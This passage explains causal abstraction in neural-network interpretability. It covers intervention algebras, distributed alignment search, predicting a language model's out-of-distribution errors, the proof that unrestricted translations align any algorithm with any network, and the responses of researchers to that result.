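In the hand-built network, each comparison has four neurons to itself. Concepts in trained networks usually share neurons, and then the usual interventions no longer work. The paper has a small example in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1 and the output is 1 only if both are. The network stores the inputs in two neurons, rotated by 20 degrees:

- y₁ = 0.940x₁ + 0.342x₂
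- y₂ = −0.342x₁ + 0.940x₂

To find the output, the network undoes the rotation and checks whether the two numbers add up to 2.

On the input (1, 1), the neurons hold 1.282 and 0.598. Suppose a researcher wants to change the stored copy of x₁ to 0 and leave the copy of x₂ at 1. If they overwrite only y₁ with 0.342, its value on the input (0, 1), undoing the rotation gives 0.12 for x₁ and 0.68 for x₂ instead of 0 and 1. The correct activations are 0.342 and 0.940, so both neurons have to change, by amounts that depend on their original activations.

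Hard and soft interventions both discard a neuron's old mechanism, including the part that carries x₂. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduce interventionals, which take the old mechanisms and return new ones. The interventional needed here computes y₁ and y₂ as before, rotates them back by 20 degrees, sets the first coordinate to 0, and rotates the result forward again.

Interventionals in general are too permissive, because any change to a model whatsoever counts as one. The paper picks out well-behaved collections of them, called intervention algebras, by two laws that hard interventions obey:

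- If two interventions target different variables, their order makes no difference.
- If they target the same variable, the later one wins.

Setting a digit of a number obeys both laws. Setting the tens digit of 347 to 9 and the units digit to 0 gives 390 in either order, and a second change to the tens digit overrides the first. The digits behave like separate variables even though the model stores a single number. Flipping a bit breaks the second law, since two flips restore the original value instead of having the effect of the last flip alone.

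Interventions governed by just these two laws behave exactly like hard interventions on some set of variables, which need not appear in the original model. To prove this, Geiger and colleagues take any sequence of interventions, delete each one that a later one overrides, and sort the rest into a fixed order. Two sequences have the same effect exactly when they reduce to the same list. Each list gives each variable at most one value, as a hard intervention does.

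The new variables come from a bijective translation, which is a reversible re-description of the model's states. The rotation back by 20 degrees is one example, and it turns y₁ and y₂ into copies of x₁ and x₂. The paper proves that any such translation is an exact transformation, and that hard interventions on the new variables correspond to an intervention algebra on the old ones. A researcher can therefore translate a network's activations, form clusters in the new coordinates, and run the same tests as before. In practice, a distributed interchange intervention translates the activations, replaces some of the new coordinates with their values from a source input, and translates back.

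Geiger and colleagues propose calling any variables obtained this way modular features, whether or not the translation is a rotation. Many interpretability researchers favour the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their activations. If it is true, rotations are the only translations needed. Geiger and colleagues call the hypothesis "too restrictive" as a starting point, because it could rule out real structure in advance. They cite a possible counterexample, the "onion" representations that Csordás and colleagues found in simple recurrent networks, which no linear method can separate.

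Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into many features, also fit the definition only loosely. One network encodes activations as features, and another decodes the features back into activations. The pair would be a bijective translation if decoding restored the original activations perfectly, but in practice it never does.

Under the open-ended definition, every reversible re-description is an exact transformation, so the definition gives no way to tell a natural set of features from a contrived one. Geiger and colleagues treat the usefulness of any particular set as an empirical hypothesis that experiments can refute. This works only if wrong hypotheses can fail the test, and critics have since proved that almost none would if the translation is unrestricted.

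## Experiments and objections that test the framework

The definition specifies when an alignment is correct, but researchers still have to find one in a trained network. In 2023 Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and three co-authors, not including Ibeling, introduced distributed alignment search, a method for doing this.

### Learning a rotation

The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. The search starts from an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations and repeats three steps:

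1. Use the current rotation to perform a distributed interchange intervention on the coordinates assigned to a variable.
2. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same interchange.
3. Adjust the rotation slightly to bring the two outputs closer together.

The network's own weights never change. In the two-neuron network that stores its inputs rotated by 20 degrees, the search would have to learn only that angle, while a rotation of sixteen neurons involves 120 angles. When training ends, the researcher measures IIA on inputs the search has not used.

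Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the result for hierarchical equality. In a network that had learned the task from examples, researchers could not match any groups of neurons to the two comparisons in the symbolic algorithm. After they rotated a hidden layer, the network matched the algorithm. The result was notable because ordinary training had produced the symbolic algorithm, while some cognitive scientists had held that only a system built to manipulate symbols could generalize properly on such tasks.

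The search trains the rotation to reproduce the algorithm's answers, so a high IIA could come partly from the search rather than the network. This risk grows as the translation becomes more flexible. One way to check is to test whether an alignment also predicts something it was not trained to predict.

### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran such a check in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tested, mainly on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whether alignments found on familiar questions could predict which unfamiliar questions the model would get wrong. Three of the five authors, Jing Huang, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, also worked on the 2025 framework paper.

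One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. The algorithm checks the price against each limit and combines the results. The model answers 96% of these questions correctly in the familiar format, but only 91% after a change such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

Huang and colleagues use a method they call counterfactual simulation to predict whether a model answers a new question correctly. They take the activations from the new question that are aligned with one of the algorithm's variables and insert them into the model's runs on old questions that it answered correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable properly for the new question, and the method predicts a correct answer.

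Each method's score is its AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. On the price questions with a changed currency, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856, compared with 0.631 for the model's own confidence and 0.627 for a probe trained to spot errors from the activations at the end of the prompt. Across five tasks, each altered in two ways, simulation did best in eight of the ten cases. On average it improved on earlier methods by 13.84%.

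The method depends on knowing a good algorithm for the task. On familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from law to algebra, the method scored 0.785, while the model's confidence scored 0.810. Huang and colleagues suggest that the algorithm is very incomplete because these questions share little beyond their format. They also found that alignments with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, until IIA came close to 1. Some early-layer alignments had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes those variables easily whether or not it answers correctly.

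These results are good evidence that an alignment can capture something real about a network. But all the alignments were linear, whereas the definition allows any reversible translation.

### Why an unrestricted translation always succeeds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the translation, the definition excludes almost nothing. Their Theorem 1 states that any algorithm for a task matches any network, after every interchange intervention, under some reversible translation of each layer. It makes five assumptions:

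- One can list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list is infinite. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
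- The network solves the task.

The strongroom door can illustrate the proof. Suppose a network correctly computes whether the door opens, and has a hidden layer of two neurons whose activations are different for each of the four combinations of keys. A contrived algorithm, also correct, first computes Z, which is 1 if exactly one key is turned and 0 otherwise, and then opens the door if key A is turned and Z is 0.

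We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. The translation maps the layer's activations for each input to that input's number, written twice, so the activations for input 3 become (3, 3). We assign the first coordinate to Z. Because this coordinate identifies the input, we can easily read off the value of Z, which is 0 for inputs 1 and 4, and 1 for inputs 2 and 3.

With input 3 as the base and input 1 as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 3), which never occurs in an ordinary run. In the algorithm, the same interchange leaves key A turned and changes Z to 0, so the door opens. We therefore define the translation so that (1, 3) stands for some unused pair of activations that makes the network output "open". We do the same for the other eleven mixed pairs, choosing activations that produce the same output as the algorithm. If every pair gets its own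 activations, the translation is reversible, and the network passes every interchange intervention.

The network contributes very little to this success beyond keeping the inputs distinct and being able to produce either answer. The translation carries out the algorithm. The general proof applies the same idea layer by layer. There are always unused activations left, because the inputs can be listed and no list can contain all the real numbers.

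The last assumption is necessary because the translation cannot change what happens in an ordinary run. If the network gives a wrong answer with no intervention, its output already differs from the algorithm's, so the theorem does not cover untrained networks or networks that have failed to learn the task.

### Flexible translations in practice

Proving that a translation exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues repeated distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation.

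The first experiment used a hierarchical equality task and a small network with three layers of sixteen neurons. With a linear translation, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the two comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the comparisons are easier to find earlier in the network. With a non-linear translation, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so this apparent difference between layers disappeared. The non-linear translation also reached an IIA of more than 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

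The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second name in the first sentence is also the giver in the next. Sutter and colleagues tested it on models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training.

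The non-linear translation reached 100% IIA on models of every size with random weights. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task, yet the translation still aligned them with the algorithm after training, though less accurately than before training. A flexible translation can therefore succeed in practice in cases like these, which the theorem does not cover.

Linear translations, by contrast, came close to a perfect IIA on the largest model only at the end of training, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance. They therefore seem to better measure what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear translations sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, so they too may learn part of the task themselves.

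How damaging these results are depends largely on whether the translations generalize. Sutter and colleagues call the translation in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When they trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. But the translations that scored well on random networks did so on new inputs of the same kind as the training data. Testing on held-out data is therefore not enough, and the test inputs must also differ from the training inputs in some way that should not matter to the algorithm.

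### Control and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They compare it with an older philosophical dispute in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, under simple theories of computation, almost any physical object would count as running almost any program. Ibeling wrote none of the replies to critics discussed in this section.

One of their own examples illustrates their position. A circuit for hierarchical equality computes the final answer in a single step from all four shapes. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses the record. The record and the answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so a reversible translation turns this circuit into the familiar algorithm with two comparisons. Setting the first comparison to "match" in the translated version requires setting the record to "match" in the original circuit and also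 rewiring the answer to depend only on the second pair.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to count an intervention that rewires the circuit as evidence that, in a minimal sense, the circuit makes two comparisons. The translated interventions give perfect control over the circuit and can change either comparison without disturbing the other. If causal explanation is about control and what-if questions, the three see no reason to exclude these interventions. A rule that admitted only "natural" interventions, or only those on genuine representations, would need some other justification.

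Geiger, Harding and Icard add that a true claim of this kind may explain very little, because people usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child uses the general algorithm, we can expect success with up and down arrows too, as long as the child can tell them apart. A contrived translation doesn't support this prediction, because nothing in the system itself ensures that arrows will produce the right value of "same" or "different". They therefore want stricter limits on translations when the aim is explanation, and they expect the right limits to vary with the task and the kind of system.

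This is a substantial concession, because an alignment that satisfies the definition is no longer enough for a useful explanation, and the additional requirement has not yet been stated precisely. The reply also overstates how hard the contrived translations are to learn. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear translations succeeded easily with two of the three algorithms they tried for the equality task. The third algorithm copies the first shape and does everything else in the final step, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of translation.

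Allowing only linear translations would remove the problem, but it would be a mistake if language models store some variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that they do, including work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a helix. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard count the findings on multi-dimensional features as linear because a rotation can isolate the flat plane in which a circle lies. The onion representations are a clearer case of non-linear storage, but they occur in small recurrent networks.

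### Several explanations for one network

Even a restricted search may yield more than one answer. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it.

Matching more than one algorithm is sometimes harmless. A network that matches the algorithm with two comparisons also matches a coarser one that keeps only the first comparison and does the rest in one step, and these two descriptions are compatible. The one-step circuit is a harder case because the record of the first pair plays no role in one description but is essential in the other.

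Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers accept this and report which explanations their evidence leaves open. They use the causal hierarchy to match claims to evidence. A probe that predicts refusals from a model's activations shows only that the information is present. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses harmful requests, the activations have a causal effect on refusal under the tested conditions. Other mechanisms may also cause refusals, and this one may not work against new attacks. Researchers may also ask what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt.

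Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims about language models as very hard to verify. But it is easy to rerun a network with chosen activations changed, so the difficulty is knowing what those activations mean. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can determine from it which of the two a feature represents.

One critic has posed a puzzle for causal abstraction that arises from the same difficulty. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. A hidden unit copies x₁, the output copies the hidden unit, and x₂ has no effect. Suppose the only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A researcher proposes an algorithm that copies its input to an intermediate variable and then to the output, and aligns the algorithm's input with x₂. The alignment passes every test on the hidden unit because x₁ and x₂ are equal on both permitted inputs. But it identifies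 the wrong input as the cause of the output, and on (1, 0) the algorithm predicts 0 when the network gives 1.

Adding the condition "x₁ equals x₂" to the explanation makes its predictions correct, but it still gives the wrong account of how the network works. The direct remedy is to test inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ. That is easy for this tiny network, but in a language model nobody knows in advance which input features have always occurred together. Geiger, Harding and Icard raise the same worry about alignment search, which may find a variable that exists only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it.

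A proposal from category theory would restrict alignments instead of inputs. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) define a mechanism-level abstraction, which requires every mechanism of the algorithm to correspond to a definite part of the network. They prove that, for deterministic models such as neural networks, a constructive abstraction meets this standard exactly when its clusters are "simple", meaning that one variable's cluster can influence another's only through the clusters of the second variable's direct causes.

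The contrived account of the strongroom door fails this test. In the algorithm, key B affects the door only through Z. In the translated network, the spare coordinate also depends on key B and feeds directly into the output, creating a path that bypasses Z. So the test rejects at least this artificial alignment without relying on linearity. But it may be too strict for trained networks, because it counts every path, however weak, and unused activations usually carry some information about the input. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often their condition holds in interesting cases.

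Until researchers agree on a restriction, they can at least state which one they are using. In *Position*, a paper on disclosing assumptions, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal claims required. Two people then coded a sample of thirty papers and again found no such section, although the counts for some other failings depended on the coding rules. The first ten were not a random sample, and a paper can state its assumptions without a separate section. Lin and Liu ask researchers to list their assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For an alignment search, researchers would state which translations and inputs the search allowed and report the IIA that the same search reaches on a network with random weights.
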